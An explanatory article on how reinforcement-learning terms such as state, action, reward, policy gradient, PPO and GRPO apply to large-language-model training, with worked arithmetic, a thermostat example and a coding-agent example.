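# How the concepts of reinforcement learning apply to the training of large language models

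## Reinforcement learning and language-model training: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead get most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Developers then train the model further, and much of this later training now uses reinforcement learning algorithms. Researchers have also adopted the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, calling the model a policy, the pieces of text it writes actions, and the score it receives a reward. Some of these terms fit language models exactly and others only loosely, and telling which is which requires definitions from both fields.

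### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor. At each step, the agent observes the state and takes an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

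Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the transition rule is the physics of the room. Suppose the reward is one point for every minute that the room stays within two degrees of the target. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained thermostat switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings widely. After many rounds of trial and error, it learns to heat below 70°F and stop above it. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has only the points to learn from.

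One complete run, say a single day, is an episode, and researchers also call a sampled run a rollout. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a point three minutes away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 now. The aim is the policy with the highest expected return, "expected" meaning averaged over everything that chance could do:

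J(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

Here π is the policy and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

The value of a state is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from there. A freezing room has a lower value than a warm one because the thermostat will earn no points for some minutes, whatever it does. The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average from the same state, so switching the heater on in a freezing room has a positive advantage even though the state's value is low. Since the agent rarely knows the true values, many algorithms train a separate network, the critic, to estimate them. The heater may run for twenty minutes before the first point arrives, so the agent also has to work out which earlier actions were responsible for the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

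Two variants of the MDP are common in the language-model literature. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives observations but never sees the full state. The thermostat would face this problem if it had only one sensor, in the hallway, and had to estimate the temperature in the rest of the house. A contextual bandit is a one-step problem in which the agent sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward. This would be the thermostat's problem if it set the heating once in the evening and got a single rating in the morning.

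### The stages of language-model training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3). Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, the software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The response is everything the model writes after a prompt, including any reasoning before the answer. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of its probability is a sum with one term per token.

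Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each actual next token across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but follows requests unreliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this unreliability to the objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to different data. Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to raise the probability of the response tokens given the prompt. In both stages, the training text supplies a correct next token at every position.

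In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a score for each, usually only at the end. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, human rankings for 33,000, and another 31,000 prompts without human labels for the reinforcement-learning step. They also subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this step.

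Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the response. For example, the verifier may compare a final answer with the known answer or run unit tests on code. The learning algorithms stay the same.

Developers sometimes repeat or reorder these stages. According to Lambert, the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, began with fine-tuning on over 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by a long RLVR run. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems, and finished with reinforcement learning using both verifiers and reward models.

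### The correspondence

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to apply these terms to language-model training, and the right-hand column below follows it. The middle column keeps the thermostat example for comparison.

| Term | Thermostat | Language model, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | The prompt plus the tokens written so far |
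| Action | Heater on or off | The next token |
| Transition | Physics of the room | Append the token to the text |
| Reward | One point per minute near 70°F | Usually zero until the end, then one score from a reward model or verifier |
| Discount factor | 0.9 in the example above | Usually 1 |
| Policy | Rule for switching the heater | The model's next-token probabilities |
| Episode | One day | One response, up to the end token or the length limit |

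The language model differs most from the thermostat in the transition row. The same thermostat action in the same state may lead to different temperatures, because someone can open a window. When a model writes a response on its own, the chosen token fully determines the next state, and all the randomness comes from the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same table and calls the match exact at the level of token generation. That seems right for a single response without tools.

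Authors differ on whether the action is a single token or the whole response, though the disagreement is milder than it looks. The table shows the token-level view. Lambert's textbook takes the response-level view, in which the whole response is the action and the prompt is the only state. It states that "No state transitions exist", because the response to one prompt does not affect which prompt comes next. But in *Lecture 3* of the accompanying course, Lambert presents the token-level table himself and describes token and whole response as two views of one process. Wolfe's overview of reinforcement learning for language models also accepts both views and notes that different algorithms tend to go with different views. Ouyang and colleagues combined the two by calling their setting "a bandit environment" while applying the KL penalty to each token.

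### A small running example

Suppose a model receives a mathematics problem, and its first token commits it to either a careful method (C) or a guess (G), each with probability 0.5. The final answer is right with probability 0.8 after C and 0.2 after G. A verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 summarize everything the model writes after the first token. They stay fixed in this example, so training can change only the first choice.

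The expected reward at the start is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the best possible policy, which always chooses C, would earn 0.8 on average. In the terms above, the prompt has value 0.5, the state after C has value 0.8, and C has an advantage of +0.3 while G has −0.3. The training algorithm gets only sampled responses, each marked 1 or 0, and has no access to the numbers above.

### The policy-gradient rule

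Nearly all reinforcement learning on language models uses one rule for turning such a pile into an update. Sample some actions, look at the return that followed each, and raise the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to its return minus a baseline. Where the return falls below the baseline the difference is negative, and the same rule lowers the probability. As a formula, for the action aₜ in state sₜ:

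Δθ = α · ( Rₜ − b(sₜ) ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, Δθ for the change to them, and α for the step size. Rₜ is the return from step t onward. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The baseline b(sₜ) can be any number that does not depend on which action the policy sampled; an average score is a common choice.

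Shen and colleagues derive the rule from the objective. Expected reward is the sum of the rewards for every possible response, each weighted by the response's probability, and there are too many responses for any computer to enumerate. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the algorithm can estimate the gradient of the sum by averaging over sampled responses. The logarithm of an episode's probability splits into terms from the policy and terms from the transition rule, and the transition terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on θ. The algorithm therefore needs no model of the environment. It also does not need to differentiate the reward, so a test suite that returns only pass or fail can serve as the reward.

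In the running example, a single parameter θ controls the first token. The probability of C is 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0. At that value, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for C and −0.5 for G, so increasing θ makes C more likely.

| Sampled response | Share of samples | Push on θ, no baseline | Push on θ, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, right | 40% | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Careful, wrong | 10% | 0 | −0.25 |
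| Guess, right | 10% | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Guess, wrong | 40% | 0 | +0.25 |
| Average | | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Both columns average to +0.15, the true slope of the expected reward, so the baseline introduces no systematic error. In general, its effect cancels on average because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so pushing them all equally changes nothing. The baseline does reduce noise, lowering the variance of the individual pushes from about 0.10 to 0.04. Without it, half the samples contribute nothing. Even with it, one sample in five pushes the wrong way. These samples are lucky guesses and careful attempts that failed, and only averaging over many samples removes their effect.

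The rule assumes on-policy data, meaning samples from the current policy. An update changes the policy, so the old samples become slightly off-policy, meaning that they come from another policy or an older version of this one. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers prefer to reuse a batch and correct for the mismatch with the importance ratio. This ratio is the probability of a sample under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, its ratio is 1.2.

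*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several update steps on each batch of samples. PPO weights each action by its importance ratio and usually uses a critic to estimate advantages. It clips the ratio, which removes any benefit from moving an action's probability more than a set margin, such as 20 per cent, above or below its value when the batch was sampled.

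Researchers generally take the token-level view when they apply PPO to language models. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a set-up in which the end token receives the reward model's score and every other token receives only its share of the KL penalty. Full RLHF uses four networks: the policy and the critic, which are trained, and the reward model and the reference model, which are frozen. Shen and colleagues note that the critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and that it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or binary (right or wrong).

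### GRPO and its arithmetic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = ( score of response i − group mean ) / group standard deviation

and every token in that response receives the same number.

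Take 8 responses of which 2 are correct, with scores of 1 and 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two correct responses together weigh as much as the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign. (This follows Shen and colleagues' formula, which divides by 8 inside the standard deviation; dividing by 7, as statisticians do for a sample, would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

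The weights depend on how hard the prompt is for the current model. With 4 of 8 responses correct, the average for the running example, each correct response gets +1 and each incorrect one −1. With 1 of 8 correct, the correct response gets +2.65 and each incorrect one −0.38. With all 8 correct or all 8 wrong, every score equals the mean and the group contributes no reward signal. Other critic-free methods also subtract an average over sampled responses. GRPO added the division by the standard deviation, and Shen and colleagues trace several of GRPO's statistical biases to that step.

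### A short history

Reinforcement learning was applied to text before RLHF. Early systems maximised automatic scores that measure overlap with a reference text, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the automatic score with a reward model fitted to human choices, and used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories and summarise articles. The summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers had asked the labellers only for accuracy, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that the labellers liked this copying more than the researchers did. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) continued the method in larger batches, starting from a fine-tuned model. In 2022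 Ouyang and colleagues extended it from summaries to a wide range of instructions with InstructGPT, and their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2025 DeepSeek-R1 showed that GRPO with verifiable rewards could produce strong mathematical reasoning. Developers have since moved on to agents, especially coding agents, which write a command, read the output and act again over many turns. In that kind of training, a tool or a website supplies part of the text, so the next state is no longer determined by the model's own token alone.

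## State and environment: the text so far and what lies outside it

A state, in reinforcement learning, is whatever information makes the past irrelevant to the future. This is the Markov property, which as a formula reads:

P( sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ ) = P( sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₀, a₀, … , sₜ, aₜ )

The reward rₜ stands next to the new state because the past must also be irrelevant to the score.

Some descriptions of a situation lack this property. Suppose the thermostat's radiators stay hot for ten minutes after the heater goes off. A room at 68°F will get warmer if the radiators are hot and colder if they are cold, so the room temperature alone is not a state. Adding the radiator temperature to the description fixes this. Similarly, the last token of a text is not a state on its own. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a text that ends in "brown",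 a word that contains too little of the history to be a Markov state.

In language-model training, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. It has the Markov property trivially, because it contains the whole past. Weather would have the property too if its state were the full record of all earlier weather. Describing text generation as a Markov decision process therefore tells us very little about language, since the description follows from how the state is defined. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) accept that the standard set-up has the Markov property but point out the drawback that its state grows with every token.

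### What follows from appending

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes the transition rule as f(s, a) = s | a, where the bar means "followed by". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this rule "deterministic and known".

"Known", unlike "deterministic", means that a program can work out the next state without trying the action. Sun and van der Schaar put language models in the same class as board games in this respect. They put Atari games, StarCraft and robotics in the other class, where the agent has to act to find out what happens.

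Appending a token also never deletes earlier ones, so each state has only one possible previous state, the same text without its last token. The states that follow a prompt therefore form a tree, with one path to each. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the tree has about 16 billion states two tokens in. In the running example, the careful branch and the guessing branch never meet, even if both later arrive at the same equation. Past the opening of a response, training almost never visits the same state twice, so the network has to generalise what it learns from one state to similar text.

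In Go, by contrast, many orders of play lead to the same board position. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that language models lose a lot by not using states that different histories can share. Their simplest test is a combination lock with ten positions and two buttons. The correct button moves the lock forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained two small networks with the same algorithm. One received the current position, which has only ten possible values. The other received the list of earlier button presses, and nine presses can form 2⁹ = 512 different lists. The first network learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the second still failed after 800,000.

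Yuan and Xie then trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on three kinds of puzzle. One version used the history of actions as its state, and the other used the current state of the puzzle. Accuracy was higher with the current state, rising from 92.3 to 97.1 per cent on Sudoku, from 2.5 to 76.1 on the box-pushing game Sokoban, and from 0.2 to 75.0 on the number puzzle Futoshiki.

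The text so far contains all the information in the current board, since anyone could recover the board by replaying the moves from the starting position. These large gains therefore do not show that the text fails as a state. The experiments concern how easily a model can learn from it. Some of the gain probably comes from the policy no longer having to reconstruct the board before every move. Puzzles also have an obvious compact state. For mathematics, Yuan and Xie suggest using the set of lemmas established so far, but extracting that from pages of reasoning looks much harder than updating a Sokoban grid.

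An earlier state is easier to restore in text than in most environments, because copying the text copies the state. Training can save any prefix, return to it later and sample fifty continuations, which some methods use to estimate values. Returning to the prefix only requires running the model over it again, which is fast compared with generating new text. A robot that has dropped a plate, by contrast, can't return to the state before the drop.

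Developers can also edit a prefix before restarting from it. Aghajohari and colleagues tested budget forcing on R1-Distill, a family of smaller reasoning models from DeepSeek. This method cuts a response at the point where the model finished reasoning, adds the word "Wait" and has the model continue. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 29.3 to 24.6 per cent, while that of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 68.9 to 70.2 per cent. On one geometry problem, the smaller model found the right answer, 113, confirmed it after earlier restarts and then changed it to 15. An edited prefix is a valid state, but the policy may rarely reach it by itself and may behave badly from there.

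The only sources of chance are the choice of prompt and the sampling of tokens. If the software always took the most probable token, the prompt would determine the entire response, apart from small numerical differences between computers.

### What remains of the environment

For a single response, the environment consists of a prompt dataset, string concatenation and a grader. The dataset supplies the initial-state distribution, from which the starting state is drawn. Aghajohari and colleagues remark that this environment is so trivial researchers often don't mention it. The response-level view treats the whole response as one action, so it doesn't need concatenation.

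In their main experiment, the environment consisted of only about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, a rule for extending the text, and a checker that gave 1 for a correct answer within the token budget and 0 otherwise. The token budget is part of the environment because it ends the episode. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, is part of the policy.

Language-model developers write or choose every part of a single-turn environment, whereas a robot's designers have to work with the gravity and furniture already there. Removing the easy problems from the dataset changes the environment, just as moving the furniture would change the robot's. The model only has to discover how the grader will score each response, because the whole prompt is visible and each new token is predictably added to the end of the text.

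### When the model no longer sees the whole past

The simple picture assumes that the model keeps all the earlier text. Some systems drop the oldest text when it no longer fits in the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a model with a window of K tokens as a Markov chain of order K, meaning that the last K tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. The contents of the window can therefore serve as the text part of the state. But the states no longer form a tree, because different texts can lead to the same state. With a window of three tokens, "A B C D" and "X B C D" both become "B C D".

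The reward can also break the Markov property. Suppose the grader reads the full response and gives a point if it began with A. The same window can then lead to different scores, depending on text that has left the window. The window is now only an observation, and the problem is partially observable. Sun and van der Schaar's definition avoids this by ending the episode when the window is full.

In sliding-window attention, each token draws directly on only a fixed number, K, of the tokens before it, but nothing resets the model's stored vectors. As Aghajohari and colleagues explain, information from outside the window can survive in the vectors computed for tokens still inside it. The last K tokens are therefore a complete state only if those vectors are included.

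When a model reasons in continuous vectors, it feeds a vector back into itself in place of a sampled token. If this step involves no randomness, the text and the model's weights determine the vectors, so the text so far is still a state and the vector steps are part of the policy's internal computation. If the step adds random noise, two runs with the same text can contain different vectors, so the state has to include them.

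Treating the vectors as states makes the transitions depend on the parameters θ, because the rule that turns one vector into the next uses the network being trained. The policy-gradient derivation assumes that the transitions are independent of θ. A saved vector also goes out of date when training changes the weights, while saved text does not. Aghajohari and colleagues sketch an MDP whose state is the model's store of intermediate vectors, but they present it as theory and knew of no one who had built it.

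Delethink deliberately limits the state. The model first reasons for up to 8,192 tokens. The software then clears the context and builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096 tokens. The model writes up to 4,096 more tokens before the next reset. With five chunks, it can write up to 8,192 + 4 × 4,096 = 24,576 tokens, although its context never holds much more than 8,192 tokens besides the question. Other earlier reasoning is lost unless the model restates it in the part that carries over.

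Delethink uses fixed chunks to reduce computation. In a standard model, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so total computation grows with the square of the length. With fixed chunks, it grows in proportion to the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training with an average of roughly 95,000 reasoning tokens would take 27 months on one Nvidia H100 processor in the standard set-up and 7 months with Delethink. At the 24,000-token budget, the saving was modest, partly because Delethink processes many tokens twice. Each training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 seconds in the standard set-up.

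The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill for 1,000 steps with Delethink and, separately, with standard training, using a 24,000-token budget for each. The Delethink model was at least as accurate as the standard one on three mathematics competitions. When the researchers let both models reason for longer than in training, the standard model's accuracy levelled off, while the Delethink model's kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. They then trained the Delethink model for another 150 steps on harder problems with a 96,000-token budget, and it reached 49 per cent accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

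Most mathematical reasoning apparently needs only a bounded state, at least in a model of this size. Crosswords are harder, since the solver has to keep track of a growing grid. Aghajohari and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, without Delethink training. With a bounded state, both did about as well as with ordinary reasoning on 7 × 7 puzzles but worse on 14 × 14 ones. They also say the approach could never work for retrieving facts from across a long document.

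Delethink keeps the deterministic transitions and the ability to restart from any state. Its states no longer form a tree, because different pasts can end in the same carried-over text. The deleted reasoning cannot affect the score, since the checker uses only the final answer. But the text alone is not quite a Markov state, because the episode ends after the fifth chunk and the text does not show which chunk is running. The same text is more likely to lead to a correct answer in chunk two than in chunk five, so strictly speaking the state must also include the chunk number.

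The learning algorithm must also account for the resets by using each token's probability given the text the model had when it wrote that token. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore compute the loss separately for each chunk and add up the results. Joining the chunks into one long transcript would give the wrong probabilities.

A written summary can replace the carried-over tokens. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, trained agents for simulated household tasks (the ALFWorld benchmark) and science tasks (ScienceWorld). After each step, the model updates a short progress note using the previous note, its last action and the new observation. It then chooses its next action based on the note, the latest observation and the current subtask. With Mistral-7B as the underlying model, the agent scored 97.0 on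 unfamiliar household tasks, against 76.9 for the best alternative, and 75.2 on unfamiliar science tasks, against 65.1. These gains cannot be attributed to the summary alone, because the method also split tasks into subtasks and learned from expert demonstrations.

A summary counts as a state only if it includes everything that bears on the future. If it omits that a drawer is locked, that situation looks the same as one in which the drawer is unlocked. The model also samples the summary as an action and then reads it as part of the next state.

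### Agents and the world behind the text

The locked drawer is part of a world outside the text, and agents that use tools normally act in such a world. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe this interaction as a partially observable MDP. The environment has a hidden state sₜ and emits an observation oₜ. The policy chooses an action aₜ based on the history hₜ of all observations and actions so far. In their example, a simulated online shop called WebShop, the model reads the current page and writes an action, such as a search or a click on "buy now", and the shop returns the next page.

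The history still trivially meets the Markov definition because, as before, it contains everything the agent has seen and done. One can therefore treat the transcript as the state and the whole problem as an MDP. Transitions then look random because the same action after the same transcript can return different pages, depending on the hidden parts of the world.

Liu and colleagues' formula for the probability of an episode τ also shows how to train on such transcripts. With the policy's terms moved to the front, it reads

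p(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × ∫ μ(s₁) ∏ₜ E(oₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ds

Here μ is the distribution of the starting state, P determines how the hidden state changes, E produces the observations, and the integral averages over the hidden states. Only the first product depends on the model's parameters, so only the model's own tokens contribute to the policy gradient. Training code normally sets the loss to zero on tokens from a tool or a user, though the model still reads them. Without this mask, a successful episode would also raise the probability of the tool output in it, training the model to write output such as "all tests passed" itself.

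Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of training with the older kind point by point in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They describe the older kind as having a horizon of 1, meaning one action per episode. The table below follows their comparison, and the last column applies it to an invented coding task.

| | Single response | Agent | Coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
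| State | The prompt | A hidden world that changes over several steps | Files, installed packages, running programs |
| What the model sees | Everything | Part of the state | Bug report, opened files, test output |
| Actions | Text | Text and tool calls | Reasoning, and commands to open, edit and test |
| Transition | Straight to the end | May be random | A command changes a file or returns a result |
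| Reward | One score for the response | A score for the task, sometimes also for steps | 1 if the final tests pass |
| Objective | Expected score | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Here, the chance of passing |

In the coding task, a program rejects 29 February in leap years. The agent runs the tests and sees one failure out of twelve. It opens the file that handles dates, finds the wrong rule and rewrites the line. The tool returns only a message that the save succeeded. The agent runs the tests again, sees all twelve pass and submits its work. A grader then runs tests that the agent never saw and gives a reward of 1.

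The agent opened one file out of perhaps hundreds and could only guess what the others contained. After the edit, the second test result depended on the contents of the whole disk, not on the short message confirming the edit. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) call their coding and phone-control tasks partially observable, but they write each new observation as a function of the previous observation and the action. Taken literally, that works only when the observation shows everything relevant.

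Fixing the same bug could also be a single-response task, in which the prompt contains the whole file, the response is a corrected version, and the grader runs the tests. Hidden state distinguishes the two kinds of task better than Zhang and colleagues' horizon does, because the horizon depends on how the task is described. A response of 24,000 tokens has a horizon of 1 in the response-level view and 24,000 in the token-level view, but a file that the agent has not opened is hidden in both views.

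Zhang and colleagues also distinguish text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from tool calls, which query or change it. This distinction fits the coding agent's private reasoning but fits conversation less well, because an ordinary sentence to a user can change what the user writes next.

Several convenient properties of text disappear when part of the environment is hidden from the model. Suppose one of the tests used to score a code repair needs a network connection that fails one time in ten. A correct repair then earns the reward in only 90 per cent of episodes, and two agents that write the same tokens can get different scores. In methods such as GRPO that compare several attempts, some of the difference in reward between attempts then comes from chance events outside the policy.

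The transition rule is also no longer known in advance, so an agent generally has to visit a website to find out what it returns. The policy gradient can still be estimated, because that requires only samples, but collecting them now requires a running environment. Liu and colleagues train a simulator on recorded episodes to evaluate new agents without live runs, which cost money and can have irreversible effects.

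The difference between the text and the environment matters most when developers restart an agent from an earlier point. If they copy the transcript from just before a file was edited, the file stays edited, so the agent reads about the old version while working on the new one. A proper restart also needs a snapshot of the files, packages and running programs. Developers can take one if the agent works inside an isolated virtual machine, but restoring it does not undo effects outside the machine, such as a customer having read an email. Replaying the recorded commands from the beginning helps only if every command gives the same result the second time.

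The transcript still grows by appending, so the possible transcripts still form a tree, but they no longer match the states of the world one to one. An unopened file can have different contents under the same transcript, and two different sequences of commands can leave identical files behind. Yuan and Xie propose giving coding agents a snapshot of the current code, together with test or compiler logs, instead of a history of changes. For a small program, the snapshot would reveal much of the hidden state. A large codebase may not fit in the context window, and the state of an outside service would still be hidden.

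## Action: a token, a whole response or a turn

The coding agent in the previous section ran the tests, opened a file, rewrote a line, ran the tests again and submitted its work. Suppose it wrote 1,000 tokens. The episode had 1,000 steps if an action is a token, but five if an action is a turn, meaning everything the model writes between one input from outside and the next. When a model answers a mathematics problem without tools, its whole response is a single turn, so an episode counted in turns has one step, and the learning problem is a contextual bandit.

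| Action | Possible actions | Steps in a 1,000-token answer | Steps in the coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | About 128,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whole response | A number with more than 5,000 digits | 1 | Does not fit, since tools write part of the text |
| Turn | As many as for a response of the same length | 1 | 5 |

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000 to the power 1,000 possible responses of exactly 1,000 tokens, too many for any program to store a separate probability for each. Even when the whole response counts as one action, the model samples it token by token, and the software computes its probability from the token probabilities.

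### The same gradient from both views

The log-probability of a response y to a prompt x is, as before, the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at step t and sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. For a response with reward R and baseline b, the policy-gradient rule therefore gives

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σₜ (R − b) · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

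The left side is the response-level update and the right side is the token-level one. They are equal because, with one reward at the end and a discount factor of 1, the return from every token is R. The equality holds for each sample, not only on average.

For instance, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The log-probabilities −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11 add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. If the response receives a reward of 1 and the baseline is 0.5, the response-level update multiplies the gradient of the total log-probability by 0.5. The token-level update multiplies each token's gradient by 0.5 and adds the results, which gives the same update. Grouping the tokens by turn also gives the same update, as long as the sum excludes text from tools.

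Some common additions make individual updates differ between the token level and the response level but leave the average update unchanged. A critic supplies a different baseline for each token, which doesn't change the average update because a baseline may depend on the state. With a KL penalty on each token, the token-level return includes only the penalties still to come, while the response-level return includes all of them. The text so far already determines the earlier penalties, so they also act as a baseline.

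Dividing by length changes the average. GRPO's original objective divides each response's sum over tokens by the number of tokens, so each token in a correct 100-token answer gets ten times the weight of each token in an equally good 1,000-token answer.

### The bandit argument

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called their setting a bandit environment, but they trained with PPO and a critic that estimated a value at every token. *Back to Basics* argued in 2024 that treating each token as an action is unnecessary. The transitions are deterministic and known, and the reward model scores only complete responses, so the partial responses can be left out. The problem then consists of a prompt, one action (the whole response) and an end state. In practice, treating the response as one action also means giving every token in it equal credit.

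The claim about transitions is true of a single response. The model receives no outside information while it writes, so choosing the whole response at the start would work as well as choosing it token by token. The claim fails once a tool returns output, because a sensible agent waits for test results, for example, before deciding what to edit.

The claim about rewards also describes the task accurately in most cases. It holds even with a KL penalty, because the token penalties add up to a single penalty based on the probability of the whole response, and *Back to Basics* applies it that way. If a grader also scored intermediate steps, the software could add up those scores and give the sum as a reward at the end. The total would stay the same, but the algorithm would lose the information about which step received which score.

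Equal credit is a choice made by whoever designs the algorithm, and it does not follow from the task's deterministic transitions or final reward. In the running example, choosing the careful method raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, while a later token that merely completes a word may not change it at all. PPO uses a critic to estimate such differences, even though the transitions are still deterministic and the reward still comes at the end.

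*Back to Basics* also tested the argument on two tasks, summarising posts and holding helpful, harmless dialogues, using 7-billion-parameter Pythia and Llama models. The table gives the percentage of the time that GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as each one's baseline.

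| Method | Action | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | Token | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Response | Running average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses | Response | Average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The closest comparison is between the plain policy gradient and REINFORCE, which differ by 0.3 to 3.0 points. They also use different baselines, so the difference can't be attributed to the definition of an action alone. Since both baselines leave the average gradient unchanged, the gap probably comes from noise and from the difficulty of training a critic. The experiment is good evidence that short RLHF tasks don't need a critic, but gives little reason to prefer one definition of an action over another.

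The conditions were also less demanding than those for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens and whose developers often reuse samples for several updates. On the dialogue task with Llama, average responses ranged from about 17 tokens for PPO to 61 for RLOO. PPO clipped its loss less than 5 per cent of the time, and removing the clipping did no harm, which suggests that the samples were nearly on-policy.

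### Samples from a slightly different policy

Samples become off-policy for two reasons. The first is staleness, which comes from using a batch for several updates. The second is that a fast program generates the responses and a different one computes the gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of this training–inference mismatch to rounding, since computers can get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order.

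The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A rounding difference can make the router pick a different expert and sharply change the token's probability.

A token's importance ratio combines the effects of mismatch and staleness. Suppose the generating program gave a token probability 0.500, the training program computes 0.505 from the same weights, and an update raises that to 0.530. The mismatch contributes a factor of 0.505/0.500 = 1.01, and staleness contributes a factor of 0.530/0.505 = 1.05. Multiplying them gives a ratio of 0.530/0.500 = 1.06.

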